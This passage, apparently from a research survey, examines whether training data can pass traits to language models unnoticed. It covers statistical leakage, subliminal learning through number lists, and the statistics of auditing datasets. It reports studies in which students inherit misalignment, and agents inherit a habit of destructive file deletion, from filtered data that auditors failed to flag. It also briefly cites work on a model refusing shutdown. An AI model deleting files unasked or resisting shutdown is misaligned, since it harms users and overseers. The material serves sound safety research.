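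Some evidence suggests that this standard would pick out the effects that matter most. In Ye's collection, 84% of the datasets whose effects the AI auditors predicted correctly also affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those that no auditor got right. Predictable effects were apparently more robust, though 53% is still far too many to ignore.

By this definition, whether a dataset is related to a behaviour depends on the auditor, so the same data can be unrelated for a human expert and closely related for GPT-5.6 Sol. The definition is still usable because a certificate can name its auditor, just as most claims about relatedness have to name a learner. But a researcher can make data look unrelated by choosing a weak auditor or giving a good one too little time.

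The verdict also changes as people learn more, so a certificate of this kind needs a date. For example, anyone who has read about emergent misalignment will now predict that insecure code can make a model malicious. An unchanged file of insecure code has therefore become related to malice.

Better tools could also change whether a dataset is judged to be related to a trait. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment can be predicted from the base model's internal representations of the training data. They reject the popular explanation that the model takes on a new persona. If they are right, an auditor with access to the base model could predict effects that someone reading the data would miss. But their measures couldn't predict how misalignment would change when the test prompts were paraphrased or had random tokens added, so the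 method isn't yet reliable enough to define relatedness.

The most serious problem is that training data can have effects nobody predicted. Prediction is a sensible standard for a researcher who wants to claim that a model generalised in a surprising way, because that claim is about what people had reason to expect. The researcher should collect the auditors' predictions before training, since almost any connection looks obvious afterwards. But if a company about to release a model used the same standard, it would certify data with harmful effects that nobody had thought of.

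## Statistical leakage: proxies, artefacts and model-generated text

A reader can predict what a model will learn from a dataset only if something in the content indicates it. Statistical leakage depends on patterns rather than content, and it occurs in ordinary tabular data as well as in model-generated text.

### Deleting a variable leaves its proxies

Suppose a lender deletes applicants' sex from its records so that its software can't discriminate. The records still contain first names, heights and occupations. Each is a proxy for sex, meaning a feature correlated with sex closely enough to stand in for it. The software approves 50% of men and 40% of women.

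*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) proposed testing such data by trying to predict the deleted variable. In this example, the lender's decisions alone predict sex better than chance. Someone who guesses that every approved applicant is a man and every refused applicant is a woman will be right about 50% of the men and 60% of the women. The average is 55%, against 50% for a coin toss. Conversely, if no method can average more than 55%, then no lending rule based on these records can approve men and women at rates more than 10 points apart. But a tester can try only some methods, and so can't be sure that no other method would do better.

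Experts often overlook proxies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found 17 fields in which leakage had affected a total of 294 papers. In one case, the inputs to a model meant to predict high blood pressure included whether patients took drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than an older statistical method, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. They want researchers to argue that each feature a model uses is legitimate. Auditors would do well to do the same, because other features can still reveal a trait after the column named after it is deleted.

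Text contains proxies that nobody recorded as variables. Suppose the company with the owl-loving chatbot, A, collects A's answers in March and a neutral chatbot's answers in April, after an update that shortened all answers and added bullet points. Length and format now show which chatbot wrote an answer, though neither is related to owls. An auditor could easily mistake these artefacts for traces of the preference. Such artefacts can also be harmful. Much of the apparent cure in *An Emergent Mirage* depended on response length.

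Filtering can itself leave an artefact. Suppose both chatbots answer 1,000 questions about their favourite bird. A names the owl 600 times and the neutral chatbot 50 times, and a filter deletes all those answers. A then has 400 answers left and the neutral chatbot has 950, so the difference reveals A's preference. Adding more of A's filtered answers until the totals match might not remove all the evidence. If A chose the owl mainly when asked about night birds, questions about night birds would still be unusually rare in its data. An auditor who reads one document at a time can't detect either pattern, because none of the remaining answers mentions an owl.

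### Can a classifier tell two datasets apart?

A more systematic check compares the audited set with a matched control set. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2017), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a simple version. The tester mixes equal numbers of documents from both sets, trains a classifier on half of the mixture to tell which set each document came from, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the sets come from the same source, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of

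1 / (2√n)

where *n* is the number of documents in the second half. With 1,000 documents, an accuracy above about 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The test needs a great many documents to detect a weak pattern. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Classifier's true accuracy | Documents needed for the accuracy test |
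|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 600 |
| 51% | about 15,000 |
| 50.1% | about 1.5 million |

These figures also assume that the classifier has learned the pattern. If A's preference affects only the order of its numbers and the classifier only counts them, more documents won't help. If the mutual information were zero, no classifier could do better than 50%, but one classifier's failure doesn't show that it is zero.

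High accuracy doesn't show that the trait has leaked, since the classifier may be relying on formatting such as bullet points. The auditor therefore needs to test whether the text still depends on the trait among documents with the same length, format and subject. Statisticians call this a test of conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2020), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on such tests when the features held fixed are continuous. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% whatever the data looks like, its chance of detecting any dependence is also at most 5%, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

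No two documents have exactly the same value of a continuous feature, so the tester has to compare documents that are only similar. Any apparent link between the text and the trait could then come from a tiny remaining difference in the feature. To rule this out, the tester must make an assumption, for example that documents of nearly the same length are otherwise alike.

A company that controls both chatbots can avoid much of this difficulty by giving them the same questions, with the same settings and on the same day, so that only the preference differs. An auditor who receives a finished file cannot do this.

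### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Subliminal learning is the best-known case of leakage in text written by a model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported it in July 2025. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They told a language model, in its instructions, to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
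3. They discarded every answer that didn't fit a strict numerical format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This was the student, which never saw the instruction about owls.

The student then chose owls much more often when asked about its favourite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives figures from the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. Training on a model's numbers therefore doesn't have this effect by itself.

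Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, meaning one with broadly harmful behaviour. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Teachers could also pass on traits through code and through written reasoning about mathematics problems. For the reasoning, the researchers kept only examples that were correct and looked harmless.

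The researchers tried to find the traits in the data and mostly failed. Neither language models acting as judges nor a model with many of the examples in its prompt reliably detected them. The researchers also read many examples themselves and saw no sign of the traits. GPT-3.5 failed similarly when Treutlein and colleagues put statements about a hidden city in its prompt. A person with a globe could have solved that puzzle, but nobody knows how to tell from reading a list of random-looking numbers that it is connected to owls.

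The effect depended on which model the student started from. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. If the numbers had contained a message about owls in some general code, Qwen2.5 might have picked it up too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version, states the condition slightly more broadly, as base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched".

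This condition is not a safe basis for a certificate. A February 2026 study found transfer across model families despite strong data-level filtering.

### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the shared start. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ_T as it acquires a trait. Choose any input, such as a request for numbers. Let J be the Jacobian, a table showing how much each of the model's outputs changes when each parameter changes slightly. The two models' outputs then differ by approximately

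teacher's output − student's output ≈ J Δ_T

The student now takes one small training step to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs. With a step size of η, its parameters change by

Δ_S = η Jᵀ (teacher's output − student's output) ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T

To see whether the two models have moved in similar directions, take the inner product of their changes, which is positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees:

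Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η Δ_Tᵀ JᵀJ Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher. This argument doesn't depend on what the input is about. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect its output on that input, to this degree of approximation.

The result is nearly the same for language models, which produce probabilities and usually train on a different measure of error. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives a step proportional to JᵀΛJ Δ_T, where Λ depends on the probabilities the model gives each possible token. Λ is a covariance matrix, so the inner product still can't be negative.

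A model with two parameters shows what the theorem does and doesn't guarantee. Suppose the teacher's parameters change by (1, 1), and the number-writing output rises by 2 for each unit of the first parameter and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output then rises by 2 − 1 = 1. The student copies this by moving in the direction (2, −1), whose inner product with the teacher's change is positive (2 − 1 = 1). But the student's second parameter moves the opposite way from the teacher's. If a habit depended only on that parameter, the student's version of the habit would become less like the teacher's.

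The trait itself is less likely to be reversed in this way if the teacher learned it in a single small training step. Δ_T then points in the direction that reduces the error on the trait fastest, and any movement that has a positive inner product with Δ_T also reduces that error. If the models don't share a starting point, the argument fails at its first line, because their outputs would differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait.

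The effect also occurs in a small network that doesn't process language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment using a network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a few extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits using the ten outputs. The student then learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, but afterwards it recognises digits much better than chance.

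The theorem covers only one small step of the thousands in real training. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to longer training and find that part of the pull towards the teacher remains, along with other terms that the guarantee doesn't cover. A more basic problem is that the owl-loving teacher's preference came from an instruction, which left its parameters unchanged. Δ_T was therefore zero, and the theorem, taken literally, doesn't cover the most famous result. Applying it requires treating the instruction as equivalent to some small change inside the model.

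### Where the signal might be

Researchers have proposed three explanations for how numbers can carry a preference. More than one could be true, since some describe where the signal is in the data and others describe what the student learns from it.

**Entangled tokens.** A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions to represent them, so some unrelated tokens share part of their representation. Raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, suggest that a teacher that loves owls writes "087" slightly more often, and that a student that learns to write "087" becomes slightly more likely to say "owl". When they told Qwen2.5 to love the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. They expected most of the entanglement to involve low-probability tokens.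 Stopping a teacher from using those tokens cut the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%, so they evidently matter but can't be the whole explanation.

Schrodi and colleagues found that students could still learn a teacher's preference without entangled tokens. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. For example, if a teacher that prefers owls would continue a list with 412 and one that prefers cats would continue it with 87, the number is evidence of which teacher wrote it. Masking these tokens during the student's training largely prevented the transfer.

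Finding divergence tokens requires teachers with other preferences for comparison, which an auditor with an unknown dataset won't have. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement by estimating how much each piece of training data contributed to the student's preference. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of their data. For one model that had learned to prefer dogs, training on the 10% of tokens with the highest estimated influence had the same effect as training on everything. The method worked less well for a preference for elephants, and ranking whole examples instead of tokens barely worked for one of the three models. This approach also needs a student that has already learned the trait and someone who knows what the trait is.

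A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour in a particular way when added to its internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers the student trained on prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half of its preference for the animal.

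This account predicts that a trait will transfer only if a vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to Qwen2.5 never produced the preference, and students didn't learn it from numbers either. The account also suggests that transfer between different models usually fails because each model represents the same idea with different internal numbers.

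Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this. They trained a single steering vector directly on numbers from teachers told to love an animal, and the vector didn't reliably produce the preference. The method worked well only when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector.

Hadley and Gultepe's main experiment tested whether the signal depends on meaning. A cat-loving model might write 9 more often because people say that cats have nine lives. If associations like this carried the preference, damaging the model's knowledge should weaken the transfer. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Transfer instead increased by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama.

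This is good evidence that accidental connections inside a model can carry a trait, but it doesn't prove that they do in an undamaged model. The experiment covered only two fairly small models and eight animals, and the noise might have made the students easier to influence in some other way. If the conclusion is right, a better judge of meaning wouldn't help an auditor, because the numbers have no hidden meaning.

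### What passes to the student

Animal preferences are convenient to measure but not very important. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes the transfer of a skill, counting letters in a string of words, which the teacher had learned to do with 95.2% accuracy. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have strengthened an existing ability instead of supplying a new one.

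Other effects can be tiny. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports on teachers that favoured a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed to students in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10.

The student may also learn something close to the trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how the student's probability of naming each of 30 options changed. A teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise the student's probability of naming green more than that of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite.

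That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because one of the 29 competitors would come out ahead by chance in 97% of cases. The teacher's favourite therefore did better than a random option. The stronger result is that the gains clustered among similar options in all 30 experimental conditions. An auditor who tests only for emerald could therefore miss a real effect on green.

A student can pick up the subject of its teacher's preference but little of the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told one teacher to love cats and another to hate them, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. When asked what animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named the cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The result depended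 on the trait, though, because students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely called it their favourite. The students' representations of unrelated images also shifted towards the teacher's subject, although the students had trained only on numbers.

### A fragile effect that needs a lot of data

*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect "very brittle", because changing any one of many details in an experiment can remove it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Most of these studies use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. Its rank determines how many parameters it adds. In Qwen2.5, the preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and weaker at higher and lower ranks, and fine-tuning the whole model didn't produce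 it.

The student's instructions mattered just as much. At rank 32, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the standard instructions used in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and so on). With no instructions, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A tester who left out the standard instructions would have concluded that the numbers were almost harmless.

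The paper's title is too strong, however. Later experiments with more data and better-chosen learning rates produced the effect at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. A failure to transfer under one set of training conditions is therefore weak evidence that transfer will fail under others.

Chen and colleagues investigated why the effect usually needs so much data. In their experiments, the teacher's trait was a single steering vector, and the student could learn only a single steering vector, so they could measure exactly how closely the two matched. They trained some students on only the lists of numbers the teacher wrote, and others on the probability the teacher had given to every possible token at each position. Students trained on the probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists, while those trained on only the numbers fell well short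 even after tens of thousands.

The few hundred lists must therefore have been varied enough to identify the trait. The randomness of the teacher's choices held back the other students. If a teacher gives 412 a probability of 30% and 87 a probability of 29%, it still writes only one of them, and the student is trained only on that one. Beyond a certain point, training longer on the same lists made this worse, because the student began to fit the teacher's random choices. The error was lowest after 100 training updates with 500 lists, but kept falling until 880 updates with 8,000 lists.

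For an auditor, a dataset that includes a teacher's probabilities is therefore much riskier than one that contains only its text. An experiment on agents shows why even a small file of model-written text can't be assumed safe, though it may be safe in the case of number lists and animals.

### Agents that learned to delete files

An agent is a model that acts by using tools, such as commands for reading or deleting files. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, April 2026) tested whether a dangerous habit could pass from one agent to another. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, until it deleted things by habit. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing a directory or writing a report. The researchers discarded any plan that named a destructive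 tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean". Over three runs, this left 64, 245 and 127 plans, far fewer than the 10,000 lists in a typical number experiment.

They trained students on these plans and gave them 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where deletion was possible but unnecessary. In a second test, the students could investigate before acting, and their commands took effect in a simulated system. They also trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of every deletion.

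| Model | First action destructive, single plan | First action destructive, able to investigate | Episodes that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls showed that the deleting teacher's habit explained only part of the increase in destructive actions in the first test. Students of harmless teachers also became more destructive, apparently because they had learned to commit immediately to one action. This effect nearly vanished when they could investigate first, but the deleting teacher's students were still 20 points more likely to start with a destructive action than students of the reversible-action teacher.

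They then added a semantic audit. A larger language model read each plan and flagged any that hinted at getting rid of something. It was told to flag a plan if unsure. The audit removed one plan out of 1,200, and that plan contained a command the word filter should have caught. (The 1,200 seems to count all the plans the teacher wrote in three runs, since only 436 survived the word filter.) Transfer didn't fall. The average rate of destructive first actions was 41.8% with the audit and 35.5% without it.

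Differences between training runs could easily account for the increase, so it doesn't mean that the audit made things worse. The three original students ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, and removing a single plan took one of them from 8.8% to 27.8%. More importantly, the auditor found almost nothing to remove from data that still passed on the habit.

The researchers had tested the auditor on five destructive plans without filtered words and three harmless ones, and it judged all eight correctly. Five out of five shows only that recall is at least about 55%, at 95% confidence, so a better auditor might have found more destructive plans. The plans in this data were also about files and accounts, which the teacher had learned to delete, so the data was much closer to the trait than lists of numbers are to a preference for owls. That may be why so few examples were enough.

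Dang and colleagues looked for what carried the trait by comparing the teacher's plans with the original model's plans for the same tasks. A two-sample test using a classifier that only counted words separated the two sets perfectly. The teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, and the original model's about 65. But the control teachers wrote in the same clipped style, and their students mostly behaved well once they could investigate, so the difference was real but didn't explain the trait.

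When the researchers compared the deleting teacher with the reversible-action teacher instead, classifiers could still separate the sets fairly well by phrasing and less well by tool order. But the deleting teacher's surviving plans used slightly milder actions, so a student that merely copied them should have become more cautious.

After filtering, the remaining plans covered only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 tasks in the three runs, while the control teachers' plans covered all 60. The pattern of missing tasks could carry information about the teacher, and auditing plans one at a time would not reveal it. This pattern can't be the only carrier, because the filter removed little from the plans of larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and their students still became more destructive.

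The researchers never identified which feature of the text carried the teacher's habit. They suggest there may be no such feature, if imitation simply moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher also became more destructive on average in the first test, which doesn't fit the shared-start condition. But the rise was only nine points, smaller than the effect of training on random harmless tasks, so it may have nothing to do with the teacher's habit.

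### Searching for the instruction that fits the data

A result from September 2026 makes the signal look less hopeless to detect. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to write the suspect data. In theory, this should be the instruction the teacher had. For any candidate instruction *s*, the average error in predicting the data is

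error(s) = constant + average divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those the model gives under *s*

The divergence is zero when *s* is the teacher's instruction, and almost certainly positive for any other.

Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the method puts a block of adjustable numbers where the instructions would go and trains those numbers to predict the data, leaving the model unchanged. It then prompts the model to repeat its instructions in words. It builds up the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

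Hu and colleagues tested this on numbers generated by Qwen2.5 teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The search named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When a different language model, GPT-5.4-mini, proposed instructions after seeing examples and scores, it never named the animal. This supports the earlier finding that reading the numbers does not reveal the preference, but also shows that a search with the right model can recover it.

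The search also identified the animal in datasets that hardly affected students. Llama students, for example, changed very little after ordinary fine-tuning on a Llama teacher's numbers, though the numbers clearly depended on the teacher's preference. When Hu and colleagues changed how the students were trained, the same datasets did pass on the preference. A certificate of "no effect" could therefore hold for one training method but not another on the same data.

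An auditor could run this search before training a student. When Hu and colleagues diluted the numbers with unrelated ones, the search found the animal at about the dilution levels where students began to change. But 20 runs on four datasets are a small test, and all four involved a strong preference that fits in a sentence. The search was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. If the search returns nothing suspicious, the trait may be absent, or it may be hard to express in a short instruction. The search also needs a suitable model, which is hard to choose without a record of which model wrote the data.

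## Testing a dataset by training on it

An auditor who can afford to train a model on a suspect dataset can measure its effect on the trait directly. Suppose the data is a file of answers from A, the owl-loving chatbot. The test has four steps:

1. Make a control set of the same size, format and subject. Here, a copy of A without the preference could answer the same prompts.
2. Train one copy of the base model on each set, with the same settings.
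3. Repeat the training with several seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.)
4. Ask every model the same questions and compare how often the two groups prefer owls.

Seeds matter because training on similar data can produce very different models, as happened with the three students of Dang's deleting teacher. Dai and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by giving the two models in each pair the same starting parameters and data order. In all five pairs, removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing random ones. This would happen by chance once in 32 times, so a test with five pairs can't give stronger evidence than p = 1/32.

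Each training run counts as one observation, however many questions the model answers. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the variance of a group's average score into two parts:

variance = (σ² + v) / n

Here *n* is the number of runs, σ² is the variance between runs, and *v* is the noise from asking a limited number of questions. Asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 shrinks *v* but leaves σ² unchanged, and only more training runs can reduce the effect of σ².

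A comparison of averages can also miss an effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found training examples whose removal greatly changed the spread of results between runs but barely changed the average. If A's answers made half the students love owls and the other half avoid them, the average might not change at all. The auditor should therefore compare the spread as well.

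The auditor also needs to know that the test could have detected the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, trained students on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning. The students showed little preference for the teacher's favourite animal on the standard questions, but more when the questions also asked for reasoning. Training a third group on data known to pass on the trait would reveal whether the test misses it.

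### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose two models trained on the audited set name the owl in 12% and 30% of their answers, and two trained on the control set name it in 10% and 14%. The average is nine points higher for the audited set, but a standard test finds no significant difference, because two runs per set are too few to rule out chance, or even a rise of 30 points. An auditor who treated this result as evidence that the audited set contains nothing related to the trait could clear almost any dataset by training very few models.

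An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin before training, such as five percentage points, and assumes that the effect is at least that large until the results show otherwise. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a rise of five points and one against a fall of five points. The dataset passes both if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5:

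interval = difference ± t × s × √(2/n)

Here *s* is the standard deviation between runs, *n* is the number of runs per set, and *t* comes from a statistical table. Suppose the auditor trains ten models on each set, *s* is 4 points, and models trained on the audited set average 1.2 points higher. With *t* = 1.73, the interval is 1.2 ± 3.1, or −1.9 to 4.3, so the dataset passes. With three models per set, *t* would be 2.13 and the interval would extend 7 points either way, so the dataset would fail even if the two averages were identical.

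For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, the auditor needs roughly

n ≈ 17 s² / margin²

That gives 11 runs per set in this example, or 12 after a correction for small samples. A margin of one point would take more than 270.

Published comparisons often use far too few training runs to establish that two methods are equivalent. Knopov compared two training methods using two runs of each, and their scores differed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods still failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that the design had about a 3% chance of producing a pass, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method.

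The spread between runs can matter more than the size of the difference. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a form that uses less compute, using eight seeds. A difference of 0.17 points on one task passed with a margin of one point, but a difference of 0.30 points on another failed even with a margin of two, because the results varied too much between runs.

The choice of margin is partly arbitrary, and an auditor could be tempted to pick a generous one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this choice by reporting the tightest margin the data support. In the owl example, this is 4.3 points. Readers can decide whether an effect of that size would matter to them.

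### The circularity objection

Training tests run into a logical problem when the trait is also the subject of the experiment. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can come to describe inner experience without having read about any. The objection has three premises:

1. The experiment asks whether the trait can arise in a model whose training data contains nothing related to it.
2. To answer yes, the researchers need a model that shows the trait after training on data they count as clean.
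3. They count data as clean only if models trained on it don't show the trait.

It follows that no result could ever count as a yes, whatever models can really do.

The argument is valid, so researchers have to give up the third premise. A company that just wants a chatbot without a preference for owls can keep that premise, because the company isn't studying where such preferences come from.

Few researchers would state the third premise outright, but it is easy to adopt after seeing the results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models on text with and without certain grammatical constructions. After filtering, the larger models scored at or below chance on three of the four constructions. The filtered models still handled the fourth, found in sentences like "There are few cars". The researchers suggest that their filter missed some examples, though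 they add that the construction is easy to learn. They may be right, and they needed cases where filtering worked because they were testing attribution tools. But in an experiment on learning without examples, assuming that the filter missed some would explain away the only positive result.

Their results on facts are even more open to this objection. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts well represented in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A sceptic could always suppose that the filter had missed another name for Poland.

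The best protection is to settle the definition of clean data, and the audit that applies it, before training. If the trait then appears, people who don't know which dataset produced it can search both this dataset and one that didn't. Finding equally little related material in both would be evidence against a leak.

### Removing suspect documents and retraining

Researchers who suspect a leak can remove the most suspicious documents and train again. If the trait still appears, those documents probably weren't necessary for it.

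Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to filter out seven behaviours that a version of OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning on about 25,000 examples. The behaviours included using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by suspected influence, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples, though refusing harmful requests was a clear exception. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce bold text either.

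The ranking methods did work when the source was narrow and known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
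| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Filtering with influence functions removed more of the risky examples than comparing activations did, but training on the remaining data produced twice as much misalignment. Either the risky examples that remained differed in influence, or the results varied a lot between runs.

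Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any chat data can bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them, though not refusal. A trait that remains after the related data is removed may therefore come from pretraining, and its presence doesn't show whether the dataset still contains related examples.

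A trait's disappearance can also mislead. In one case, removing documents seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant. And if researchers call documents related only because removing them removed the trait, they are relying on the third premise again on a smaller scale, so somebody still has to judge the documents by their content.

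### Changing the dose or the learner

Another reply is to vary the amount of suspect material and estimate how common the trait would be with none. That estimate depends on the shape of the curve at low levels, where it is hardest to measure. Suppose models prefer owls in 30% of answers when owl stories make up 4% of the data, 25% at 2% and 20% at 1%. A straight line fitted to these points gives 17.5% at zero, which suggests that the preference doesn't need the stories. But each halving lowered the rate by five points, and if that continued, the rate would be only 5% when stories made up an eighth of a percent. Unsafe images had their steepest effect at such low levels.

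An experiment that removes trait-related examples also needs a control that removes random ones. When Rosser and Lee removed more and more of the examples that a judge linked to presenting both sides, the behaviour declined, but it declined just as much when they removed random examples.

Certifying the data with one model and running the experiment on another avoids the circularity, because the experimental model may show a trait that the test model lacked. But that difference may only mean that the experimental model learned more from the same text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages had little in common with the refusal beyond words like "continue" and "existing".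 For one with 52 billion, they included a scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. A dataset could therefore pass a test on a small model and still produce the trait in a larger one.

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's does not reliably block subliminal learning, although transfer in the original experiments depended on a shared base. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs when students learned from the teacher's probabilities.

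### Tracing a trait to documents with influence functions

Researchers can also try to identify the documents behind a trait and ask independent readers whether they are related to it. Influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used to find indirect evidence for grammar, estimate each document's effect without retraining. If document *i* gets a small extra weight ε in training, the best parameters θ move by approximately

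change in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹gᵢ

As before, *gᵢ* is the gradient of the error on the document, and *H*, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training error. The parameters move less in directions where that error curves sharply. Removing one of *N* documents means setting ε to −1/N. Multiplying the change in θ by the gradient of the behaviour of interest gives the estimated change in that behaviour.

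For example, suppose a model learns a single number from the examples 1, 2, 3 and 6, with half the squared difference as its error. Its best answer is the mean, 3. Removing the 6 lowers the mean to 2, a change of −1. In the formula, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and *H* is 1, so the estimated change is −3/4. The approximation improves as the number of examples grows.

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters, which language models don't have. Grosse and colleagues therefore describe the result as a more local estimate of how the finished model would change if someone gave the document extra weight while keeping the parameters and other outputs close to their current values. They expected this estimate to miss documents that mattered because they helped a complex ability form during training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later gave the method a firmer basis by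 proving that, under certain assumptions, it approximates a document's effect traced through a long training run.

The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. The full Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's curvature from much smaller matrices. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. Rosser and Lee needed two hours on eight powerful processors to score about 25,000 documents. At that rate, 400 million documents would take about 250,000 processor-hours.

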